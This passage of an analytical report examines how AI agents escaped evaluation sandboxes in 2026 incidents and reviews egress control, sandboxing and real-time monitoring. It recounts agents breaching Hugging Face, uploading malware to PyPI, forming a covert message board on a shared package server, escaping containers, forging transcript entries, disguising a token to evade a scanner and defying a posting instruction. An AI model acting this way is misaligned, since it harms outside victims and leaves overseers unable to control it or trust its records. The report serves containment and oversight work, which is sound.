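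Irregular treats the later disclosures as the same underlying issue and traces it to this single scenario. That explains the shared name, but not everything that happened in Irregular's environments. Anthropic's incidents took place in different scenarios, and neither the upload to PyPI nor the research model's scan depended on a name. Better names would have protected one website, but the network connection would still have been open.

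Irregular puts the frequency of such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's first review found about 1 in 23,500. At rates this low, reading transcripts is a poor way to find an open connection. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six affected runs. Testing whether the machine can reach an outside address is much easier, and the result doesn't depend on what the agent later does with the connection.

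### Access by design and access by mistake

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, while Irregular did so by mistake. Outsiders faced much the same danger in both cases, but preventing it would have required different safeguards in each.

When testers choose to connect an agent to the internet, someone can ask them to justify it in writing. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools and work as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. A request for a written justification would have exposed that gap and shown that agents don't need permission to open accounts or contact strangers in order to download tools.

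A useful justification for internet access should name the services the test needs and what the agent must do with them. It should also explain why a copy inside the test network wouldn't be enough, and how the testers would notice and stop misuse. AISI has promised to require a justification each time, and OpenAI is reviewing how it assesses requests for internet access. How much these measures help will depend on whether anyone refuses a request, since testers could cite "realism" to justify almost any connection.

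An approval process can't catch a connection that exists by mistake, because nobody requests it. Anthropic attributes the error partly to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and Irregular now plans to document each exercise's set-up and agree on it with the customer. Documentation would help, but it could be wrong, as the prompts were, so someone still has to test the network.

Testers should check for internet access from every machine that an agent might come to control. The research model reached the internet through its target machines, which had their own connection. A check from the agent's starting machine alone could have missed that connection. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, so it would need to automate these checks.

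Testers need to keep checking the environment after a run starts, because it can change. They may restart a machine with different settings, or somebody may register a website under a fictional target's name. Irregular recommends checking for new overlaps before each run, and Raftari argues that testers must also verify the boundary while the agent is operating. Testers could have each machine attempt a harmless outside connection every few minutes and end the run if one succeeds.

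Connection tests find connections that are already open, but not ones an agent could force open. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models getting around controls meant to isolate them. A connection test at the start of that exercise might well have found no problem.

### How egress control works

Egress control means setting rules on which outside systems a machine may contact, and how. To reach a website, a program normally looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. The program then connects to that address and sends a request, such as one to download a file or submit a form. Testers can place controls at each of these steps.

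The most important rule is to deny by default, which means refusing every outgoing connection that nobody has approved. A list of forbidden addresses would leave gaps, because no tester could list every organisation that an agent might attack. The research model alone scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic blocks all outgoing traffic from its own computing clusters by default, although it presents this mainly as protection for its internal systems.

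Testers can limit an agent's network access to a list of approved addresses. A short list is easier to check, and each entry needs scrutiny because it gives the agent access to everything at that address. If testers approve GitHub so that the agent can download one tool, it can also read millions of other projects and, without further limits, contact their maintainers.

DNS filtering returns addresses only for approved names. It takes few resources, and refused lookups give testers an early sign that an agent is trying to get outside the network. But the filter controls only lookups, so a firewall must also block connections to unapproved addresses. The filter should not forward unapproved lookups to outside servers, because the lookup itself would carry a message out of the network.

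A DNS filter can also have flaws, so it is weak evidence that a network is closed unless testers have had a capable agent try to get past it.

Testers who allow some traffic can send it through a gateway, a separate computer that examines each request before passing it on. A gateway can distinguish requests that read data from requests that change it, which a list of addresses usually can't. But most web traffic is encrypted, so testers have to either let the gateway decrypt it or give the agent the material it needs some other way.

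All these rules should be kept outside the agent's machine, because agents in cyber tests often have full control of the computer they work on and could change or delete any rules stored there. The agent should have no login for the firewall or the gateway. The rules should also cover the practice targets, since an agent that succeeds in the exercise will control those too.

### A package repository that is safe to read

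Testers might let an agent that needs Python tools for an exercise contact only PyPI, the Python package repository. Downloading a published package does almost no harm to anyone outside the test, but uploading one is unsafe because strangers may install the agent's code.

The steps that Mythos 5 took show what different rules would have blocked:

| Step | If the list allows all of PyPI | If the agent has only a download-only copy of PyPI packages |
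|---|---|---|
| Download a published tool | Possible | Possible if the testers copied it |
| Register with an outside email provider | Blocked | Blocked |
| Open a PyPI account | Possible with a usable email address | Blocked |
| Upload a malicious package | Possible with an account | Blocked |
| Enter a security company's database | Blocked | Blocked |

A firewall that allowed access to all of PyPI would have seriously hindered the agent, because it would have prevented the agent from registering an email address. But if the agent had found a developer's leaked PyPI credentials, it would have been able to put the malicious package online. The firewall would still have stopped it from entering the security company's database afterwards.

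PyPI accepts uploads at a different address from the one that serves its packages, so testers could leave the upload address off the list of addresses the agent can reach. But GitHub uses the same main address for downloading code and for posting to other people's projects. For sites like GitHub, testers need either a gateway that checks each operation or a copy of the material they want the agent to have.

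A copy of the package repository is safest if the testers fill it before the run and then disconnect it, but an agent may need a package they left out. A service that fetches missing packages on request avoids this problem, but it needs an internet connection, and OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in such a service.

The agents should not be able to write to the copy either. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison, discusses a package cache that separately sandboxed agents shared. He warns that email and shared documents could connect people's personal agents in the same way and let something harmful spread between them like a computer worm.

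If publishing a package was the intended solution to Mythos 5's exercise, the testers could have run a practice repository inside the test network and had the fictional company's machines install packages from it. The agent could then have carried out its whole plan without any outsider receiving the malware.

### Should cyber tests run online?

For decades, security researchers have isolated the sandboxes in which they study dangerous software. After the summer's incidents, some began to argue that tests of AI models need a controlled connection to the internet. The most prominent, Irregular's chief executive Dan Lahav, told Insurance Journal (*AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026) that a test has to come as close as possible to the threat it is meant to measure. In its own account, Irregular adds that real attackers use the internet, so an offline test may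 underestimate what they could do with a model.

Federico Charosky, the founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, argues that models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not, and that "we can't put this genie back in the box". His argument supports preparing for further accidents, but it hardly justifies deliberately connecting more tests to the internet.

TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) points out that Irregular has a stake in the debate, since its own errors let models onto the internet. This does not make Lahav's argument wrong, and the firm has been more cautious in practice. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

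Critics emphasise the risk to outsiders. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, warned that there may be victims nobody knows about. Anthropic's experience supports his warning. The organisations it reached had not noticed the attacks, and its first review missed one.

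In a letter about Meta's incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for US federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure, and described misconfigurations of this kind as unacceptable. The European Union already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, though TNW notes that regulators decide whether these incidents qualify. A duty to report would help victims learn what happened, but it would not stop an agent from reaching them.

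The developers fall between the two camps. Anthropic called in July for a wider debate on how to weigh realism against risk, but the practices it set out in August make isolation the default. OpenAI plans to monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely and aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. That would be much better than finding out weeks later, but some harm could easily come before an alert. Mythos 5's package was online for roughly one hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time.

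The value of realism depends on how much an offline test underestimates a model, and neither Lahav nor Irregular's account gives a figure. Testers could measure this by running the same exercise twice, once with a well-stocked offline toolkit and once with a monitored, read-only connection. If the scores barely differed, there would be little reason to accept the extra risk of a connection. The difference probably varies by exercise. An agent moving through a simulated company network may need only tools and documentation, while a test of a whole criminal campaign may also involve researching the victim and using fake accounts.

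Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of AISI's runs, which gives a rough estimate of the risk in similar evaluations. This rate is far higher than Irregular's, but the two aren't comparable because AISI's agents knew they had internet access and its count includes milder actions, such as exposing an attack tool on the internet. Most of AISI's cases also involved Mythos 5, and a better-behaved model would probably overstep less often. Even so, a tester who connects agents to the open internet with similarly loose controls should expect some of them to misuse it.

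Simulated websites and services can replace much of what a test would otherwise need from the internet, including email providers, code repositories and the people an agent might try to deceive. They take work to build, and an agent that recognises them as fake may behave differently. Convincing replicas have another drawback if developers also use them in training. Anthropic suspects that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Mythos 5 and the internal research model both attacked real systems while describing them as simulated.

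Letting agents read from the internet is much easier to justify than letting them act on it. Reading still has risks because an agent can find leaked credentials, but it can't use them if the network blocks the login. Opening accounts, publishing code and contacting strangers all involve people who never agreed to take part in the test, and a tester's need for realism doesn't justify experimenting on them.

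## What must a sandbox enclose besides the network?

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection when they set out to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. They got out through a service that OpenAI had deliberately let them use to get software packages. Besides restricting the network, a sandbox therefore has to limit which files an agent can read, which machines its code can damage, which passwords it can find and which services it shares with other agents.

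### Containers, virtual machines and files

Inspect, AISI's open-source program for running evaluations, can run an agent's commands alongside the test's own files. *Sandboxes*, a page of Inspect's documentation, advises using this setting only inside another sandbox. Otherwise, the agent could read or change those files.

A container gives the agent's code its own view of files, running programs and network connections. But the container shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. The kernel is the weak point, because a flaw there can give code in one container control of the whole machine. *Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide, rates containers as medium-strength isolation and puts their start-up time at under a tenth of a second.

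A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to find a flaw in the simulation software before it can reach the real machine. Virtual machines generally use more memory and start more slowly than containers, which adds up when testers run thousands of agents.

On 19 July, agents at OpenAI used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of the machine running it. OpenAI now requires high-risk agent code to run in virtual machines. This requirement alone would not have closed the route to Hugging Face. On 9 July, two agents had each taken control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. When one of them tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network rules blocked it, so it went through the package service.

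Sandboxes can also hide files and secrets. A University of Cambridge guide describes a small virtual machine that lets a coding agent see the user's project but not the computer's other files or running programs. If the user signs in to Claude from inside the sandbox, the login token stays outside it.

### Matching the isolation to the task

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, treats isolation as three separate choices. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops it from escaping to or damaging the computer underneath, and network isolation controls which other systems it can contact. The toolkit offers three ways to build the environment:

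| Plug-in | What it provides | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Compose | One or more containers | Getting started with agent tests |
| Kubernetes | Many containers, started and stopped on demand | Larger and more complex environments |
| Proxmox | Virtual machines | High-risk tests |

AISI leaves the choice to the senior staff and technical leads responsible for each test. Its own July incident illustrates why they need to decide on host isolation and network access separately. The agents ran in virtual machines, which isolate the host strongly, but the network was open.

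Inspect also keeps the model outside the sandbox and sends only the model's commands in. Code that the agent runs therefore can't directly change the program conducting the test, but AISI warned that agents might one day attack that program through the material it receives from the sandbox.

Hawk, METR's system for running evaluations, lets testers set a "standard" or "strict" level for each task. The strict level blocks web searches run by the model's provider unless testers explicitly allow them. These searches happen on the provider's computers, so network rules around the sandbox don't control them. Testers can also put the scorer or a hidden set of tests out of the agent's reach, which turned out to matter at OpenAI.

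### Two months of warning signs

OpenAI trained and tested its agents in containers. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog, which fetched packages from the internet for them. Some could also read web pages through a second, centrally controlled service. Many runs used the same Artifactory credential.

On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not download. It tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory, and left a file there while trying. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. They used the credential OpenAI had given them and did not need a security flaw.

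By 26 May, information in the notes had helped agents find a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 26 May, other agents used the web-page service and leaked Hugging Face credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this relay to the July attack.

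On 26 June, agents working on a cyber test called ExploitGym used a flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials to make themselves administrators. They then installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port scan, a check of which services on a network accept connections. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

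Unlike a port scan, notes passed between supposedly separate runs are unusual in a hacking test. The agents' traffic eventually overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. Responders then discovered the administrator access, took the server offline and replaced it with a clean one. They also removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board and its significance, although responders had identified it more than a week earlier. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

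Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the run on 27 June would not alone have prevented the July attack, because new runs carried it out. But if the people who approved the restart had known what the responders discovered, they would have had good reason to separate the runs first.

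### From the repository to Hugging Face

The replacement server kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it had been partly trained while the message board existed. On 8 July, its agents found they could write messages in Artifactory folder names.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined these messages at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had used the main board by 13 July, out of tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

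On 9 July, agents took over a stranger's rented cloud machine and began using it as a relay. The next day, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processed files and exposed credentials for the company's live systems. That afternoon, agents used a second flaw to run commands on its servers. Within 13 hours, they had gone from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

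They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Schneier (2026) adds in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar test.

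### Why hundreds of agents joined in

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must retrieve a flag by exploiting one specified software weakness. Within hours of starting the main board, agents worked out how to calculate the flags from public information. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that a grader would check their records and reject any flag obtained another way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags.

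OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on a search for ready-made solutions. METR's explanation fits the evidence better because it accounts for why agents that already had a way to produce the answers kept going. Neither account suggests that the agents aimed to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, likewise thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reports.

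Together, the agents could run experiments that a single agent could not. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents with little budget left agreed to sabotage their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Lu and Bengio quote one of these agents, which acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "Peers doing it. We should continue."

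Many of the 700 attackers were responding to requests from other agents, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings. Because the attackers' decisions weren't all independent, the number is better evidence of how quickly a bad idea can spread between connected runs than of how often a lone agent would have had it.

METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents built on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR could check the number of messages much more easily than the agents' motives. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so most public information about why they failed comes from OpenAI.

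### A service that every run can change

An agent could post on the board with only the permissions it needed to install packages. METR explains that Artifactory was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. A read-only mirror of the packages would have prevented agents from creating folders.

Agents can sometimes leave messages on a service that they are only supposed to read. Some of OpenAI's agents requested web pages with invented names because Artifactory stored those names where other agents could see them. A shared mirror's contents therefore need to stay fixed during a run, and no agent should be able to see what another has requested. Thousands of agents can safely share a mirror that meets both conditions. If a test needs a service that agents can write to, each run should get its own.

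Testers should also start every run from a clean state and delete any files or data the run leaves behind. Replacing the server erased the old messages at OpenAI, but new runs still shared the replacement and could start a new message board there. Files also remained on the server between runs. On 19 July, agents built on a different research model found a stolen signing key and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to become administrators again.

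OpenAI could not reset everything the agents had used, because they had also stored files on Hugging Face and in a stranger's account on another service. During training, a model can also learn habits from one run and repeat them in the next, and cleaning a server does not remove them. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for using improvised ways to communicate. It eventually locked away the research model and stopped training it and the models derived from it.

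### Credentials that open too much

The security principle of "least privilege" is to give each account only the permissions its task requires, for only as long as it requires them. The Hugging Face attack shows how much this can matter. One agent obtained a credential for a tool that managed access to Hugging Face's servers, and used it to gain administrator-level access. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent stole a narrower, temporary credential, which let it read information about one machine and what was running there. Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

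Short-lived credentials are weaker protection against agents that work quickly. On 11 July, agents posted credentials for Hugging Face's live systems on the message board 26 minutes after obtaining them. A credential that expired after an hour would still have worked. Expiry would have limited its use on later days, unless the agents could go back for a new one. Limiting what a credential gives access to is therefore more important than shortening how long it lasts.

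Testers can avoid some of this risk by keeping credentials out of the sandbox. In METR's Hawk, a trusted program outside the agent's environment makes all the calls to the model. Even that program uses a short-lived token and never holds the provider's own key.

Testers can also plant decoy secrets, such as a fake administrator password that no task needs. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires", a category that includes such decoys. An attempt to use a decoy is strong evidence that an agent has left its task, even in a hacking test. The decoys have to be outside the practice targets, because stealing passwords from those targets may be the assignment. They won't stop an agent that recognises them or gets out without using a password.

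### Hard tasks and missing safeguards

OpenAI's tests included 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. If that share counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Time may explain part of the difference, since agents with unsolved tasks presumably worked longer and had more chances to find the board.

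OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had larger reasoning budgets. This is some of the best evidence that long runs increase the risk, though OpenAI does not report an experiment that varied only the reasoning budget. A time limit is also useful because testers who check beforehand that tasks can be solved may miss some impossible ones.

The agents also lacked most of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. The company had switched off its misuse classifiers and left out the instructions for its coding agents to stay within bounds and the second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the attack, restoring the product's instructions and harness cut attempts to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their previous rate.

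That effect is very large, but it comes from OpenAI's own early tests, which do not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the harness. The usual argument for switching off a filter doesn't apply to leaving out an instruction to stay within the exercise, unless the instruction also lowers scores on permitted targets.

### Records the agent cannot rewrite

Some of OpenAI's agents escaped their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. An agent could then make its transcript show one command while another ran. METR found clear signs of this in 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it saw were small trials, and it says the steps an agent took to set up the deception remained visible.

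OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. At the least, anyone who reads such a transcript needs a separate record of what actually ran.

Agents threatened other controls too. On 19 July, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also opened new connections in the company's cloud systems that could have exposed internal machines to the internet.

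The machine that runs an agent's commands should not be the only one that records them. Network equipment and the host computer can send their own records to a system for which the agent has no login, and reviewers can compare those records with the agent's transcript. Lu and Bengio recommend a one-way channel that copies the agent's activity to a separate monitor, so the agent cannot alter the monitor or its findings. OpenAI is adding controls to prevent agents, or any service they take over, from changing their own network limits.

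### Why each part could pass a review

A reviewer who looked at OpenAI's set-up one part at a time could have found a sensible reason for each:

| Part | Reason to approve it | What the agents used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Container without internet access | It has no direct route outside | Reaching the package repository |
| Package repository | Agents need software | Contacting the internet and one another |
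| Shared credential | It is meant only for installing packages | Posting messages and becoming administrators |
| Large reasoning budget | It shows what a model can do | Searching for ways around the test |
| Disabled classifiers | They would interfere with the test | Carrying out attacks that a filter might have blocked |

The danger came from how the parts were connected. Raftari observes that Artifactory was at once a route for packages, a target worth attacking and a shared memory for the agents. He recommends that reviewers test what an agent can reach by combining its capabilities, instead of only listing its tools.

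Reviewers can do this by treating the set-up as a network of links. Let *R*₀ be everything the agent can contact at the start, and let *N*(*x*) be everything that a system *x* can contact. If reviewers assume that the agent can take over any system it contacts, then after each step its reach grows to

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ {everything in *N*(*x*), for each *x* in *R*ₖ}

They repeat this until the set stops growing. In OpenAI's case, *R*₀ included Artifactory, so *R*₁ included the internet and every other run that used Artifactory. One step would have revealed the problem, which checking the container for a direct internet connection would have missed.

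This method assumes that any service may have an unknown flaw, which is pessimistic but reasonable for a test of how well agents find flaws. As Willison points out, JFrog's release notes for one version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. OpenAI had blocked the flaws it knew about on 6 July, and agents found another way out within two days. Fixing a flaw leaves the link in place, so reviewers need to ask whether the link has to exist. If any service may be flawed, almost everything in an ordinary company network might appear reachable, and reviewers would have to rank the links by how hard they are to exploit.

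After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment. It still plans to let high-risk runs use a service that stores copies of web pages when a specific task requires it. Agents had used an earlier version to write to Hugging Face in May, so the replacement needs the same scrutiny.

A single review also becomes outdated as engineers change the system. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes can combine to open a gap, and it is building tools that use its models to look for such gaps regularly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that independent evaluators working inside AI companies also check whether agents can bypass their restrictions. It calls for this work to be continuous, with access to the live systems, because an outsider who tests only the model cannot find a path that runs through the company's own servers.

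## What does watching an agent in real time change?

People who review a run beforehand can't foresee every route an agent will find, as OpenAI learned with its package server. Watching the run as it happens gives people another chance to intervene, but they have to stop the agent before it does harm.

### When oversight acts

A person or a program can check an action before the agent takes it, respond to an alert while the agent is still working, or read the record after the run ends. Later checks slow the agent less but prevent less.

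| Form of oversight | When it acts | Typical delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Before a step | Seconds if someone is at the screen, hours if not | A person's attention |
| Automatic blocking | Before a step | A few seconds | Computing and mistaken blocks |
| Alert during a run | After a step, while the agent continues | Minutes to hours | On-call staff and false alarms |
| After-the-fact review | After the run | Days to months | Searching large records |

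Human approval takes a lot of time when runs are long. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in the run that put a malicious package on PyPI. A person who spent ten seconds reviewing each one would have needed more than five hours. An agent running overnight would have had to wait until morning for a person's approval, whereas automatic approval takes only a few seconds.

Reviewing a run afterwards doesn't delay the agent, but it can be costly. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research's AI-assisted analysis of the OpenAI incident used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. Such a review can identify victims and reveal similar cases that a live monitor may have missed, but it cannot undo what the agent did. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

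### How long the incidents went unnoticed

| Incident | Activity | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25–28 July, including an attack lasting 34.5 hours | Alert on 28 July, all runs ended within an hour | Up to three days |
| OpenAI | Port scanning flagged on 27 June, Hugging Face attacked on 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 22 days from the first alert to the one that led OpenAI to stop the tests |
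| Google | A test in May | Notification in late July | Two to three months |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | About seven months |

The delays cover different intervals. AISI's runs from the first unsanctioned action to its discovery, while OpenAI's starts with an alert that its staff had already seen. For Google, Raftari gives the date of a notification that Irregular described, and somebody may have known earlier. Still, the delay differed greatly between the organisation that received an alert while its agents were running and the one that had to search old transcripts.

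Luck played a part in both of the faster discoveries. AISI noticed its agent because the agent used Tor. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual requests involving its package server's accounts. These requests came from activity aimed at OpenAI's own systems, separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected its data, without knowing that its own agents were responsible.

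### Is an alert fast enough?

Suppose a monitor could recognise some early sign of an attack. Let *H* be the time from that sign to the harm, *D* the time from the sign to an alert, and *R* the time from the alert until someone stops the agent. The monitor prevents the harm only if

*D* + *R* < *H*

AISI's response time *R* was at most an hour, while the attack lasted 34.5 hours. Nearly all the delay was in the detection time *D*, because nothing in the set-up was designed to detect an agent attacking outsiders.

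Real-time monitoring of the Hugging Face attack would have given responders three days to act if it had flagged the agents' forbidden internet connection, but almost no time if it had flagged only a later file upload. OpenAI's timeline shows its agents regaining internet access just after midnight on 8 July. They first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers about 76 hours later, only three minutes after uploading the file that exposed those secrets.

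OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the alert is serious, staff have up to 30 more minutes to decide whether it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. A one-hour delay starting from the first connection would have been short enough, but one starting from the upload would have been much too long. An hour would also have been too long to protect the systems that installed Mythos 5's package during the hour it was on PyPI, unless the monitor had reacted before the package was uploaded.

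The organisation running an agent can usually respond to an attack faster than the victim can, because it can shut down the agent's machine, while the victim has to find out how the intruder got in and close each route. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The agents had gained administrator access in less than 13 hours.

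Early signs are usually more ambiguous than late ones, so a monitor that reacts to them will raise more false alarms. But a long attack gives the monitor many chances to detect it. If a monitor had an independent 20% chance of recognising each suspicious step, it would have an 89% chance of raising an alert within ten steps. In practice the chances are not independent, because a monitor that mistakes an agent's target for part of the exercise may also accept every later step against that target.

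Some harms, such as the gym agent's cancellation, take a single step, and only a check before that step can prevent them.

### Anthropic's blocking monitor

After its July disclosures, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. Anthropic says that when the classifier flags such an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Since the block doesn't depend on anyone answering the alert, *R* is close to zero for any attempt the classifier recognises.

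When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and lets it continue. An agent trying to leave a sandbox can use that explanation to plan its next attempt. Ending the task instead gives the agent no explanation and no further attempts.

Every false alarm wastes a whole run. Testers can probably accept this more easily than someone whose agent is halfway through a day's work, since they run the same task many times and can repeat a run. But they would need to report how many runs ended this way, because leaving those runs out could distort the model's measured ability. Anthropic's announcement gives neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate.

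The classifier fits Anthropic's own incidents well, since each involved unintended internet access. It fits AISI's incidents less well, because those agents were allowed to use the internet and did not try to break out of their sandbox. In those cases, a monitor would have needed a description of the exercise's scope, which Anthropic now asks outside testers to provide.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, then added a modified version of the classifier. Training needs a different design because it changes the model. If a model scored badly whenever the classifier caught it, it could learn to avoid being caught rather than to stay inside the sandbox. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid this incentive, but does not explain how. By the end of August, most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or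 an updated classifier.

### Judging a sequence of actions

A monitor that looks at each action separately can miss an attack made of innocent-looking steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for very long periods, that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a login token, the model disguised the token so the scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look acceptable, but together they got around a safeguard.

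In another case, people told the same model to post the results of a programming contest only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, although the contest's own instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. The disclosure did little damage, but OpenAI could not take it back, so it would have been much better to intervene during the hour of probing.

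OpenAI paused internal access to the model after incidents like these. Before restoring limited access, it trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. If the sequence suggests that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a security boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false.

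To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It gives no rates. One missed action was a command that would have ended every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. The low severity rating may be fair given the outcome, but it is weaker evidence of what the monitor would miss next time.

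Letting the user decide whether to resume is also risky. The user knows best what the task requires, but also wants it finished. When an agent might affect other people, someone with less stake in the result should decide.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had monitors that followed reasoning and long sessions, but it used them mostly on internal coding work and did not run them on the cyber evaluations behind the attack. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, and that such a figure can look reassuring even if it leaves out a whole kind of work.

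### What a monitor can read

Network traffic is the easiest record of an agent's activity to protect, because equipment outside the agent's machine can collect it. It shows which systems the agent contacted and how much data it sent, but often not why. Data sent to an approved destination can still reach an attacker. InfoQ (2026) describes a case in which a malicious file caused Claude to send a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own file service. The transfer passed the destination check because the service was on the list of approved addresses. Anthropic then required requests to use the login token issued for that session.

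A monitor can learn much more from tool calls and their results, such as whether an agent is downloading a program or registering a false identity. These records are useful only if they are complete and genuine. METR found false entries in some of the OpenAI transcripts, and Charnock and colleagues add that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing because containers had restarted or runs had ended early.

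An agent's reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. In METR tests cited by Charnock and colleagues, monitors caught an average of 80% of bad behaviour when they could see the agent's reasoning, compared with 52% when they could not. In OpenAI's incidents, the model that disguised its token wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner, and the agents that tried to trick ExploitGym's grader were also explicit about what they were doing.

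But a model does not have to write down everything that influences its actions, and what it writes can mislead a monitor. Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning, for example, would probably have misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Training can also make written reasoning less informative, because a model rewarded partly for its reasoning may learn to write what earns the reward. Charnock and colleagues report that a technical error caused Anthropic to reward reasoning this way in 8% of training episodes in one case. They also cite 2026 findings, some from OpenAI itself, that OpenAI's newest model can do more without written reasoning and has more control over what that reasoning reveals.

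Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's explanations, while OpenAI's monitors use the agent's reasoning as evidence. Both choices make sense, because reasoning is strong evidence of a problem when it states bad intent but weak evidence of safety when it states good intent. A monitor could therefore use reasoning to raise an alarm and rely on other evidence to dismiss one.

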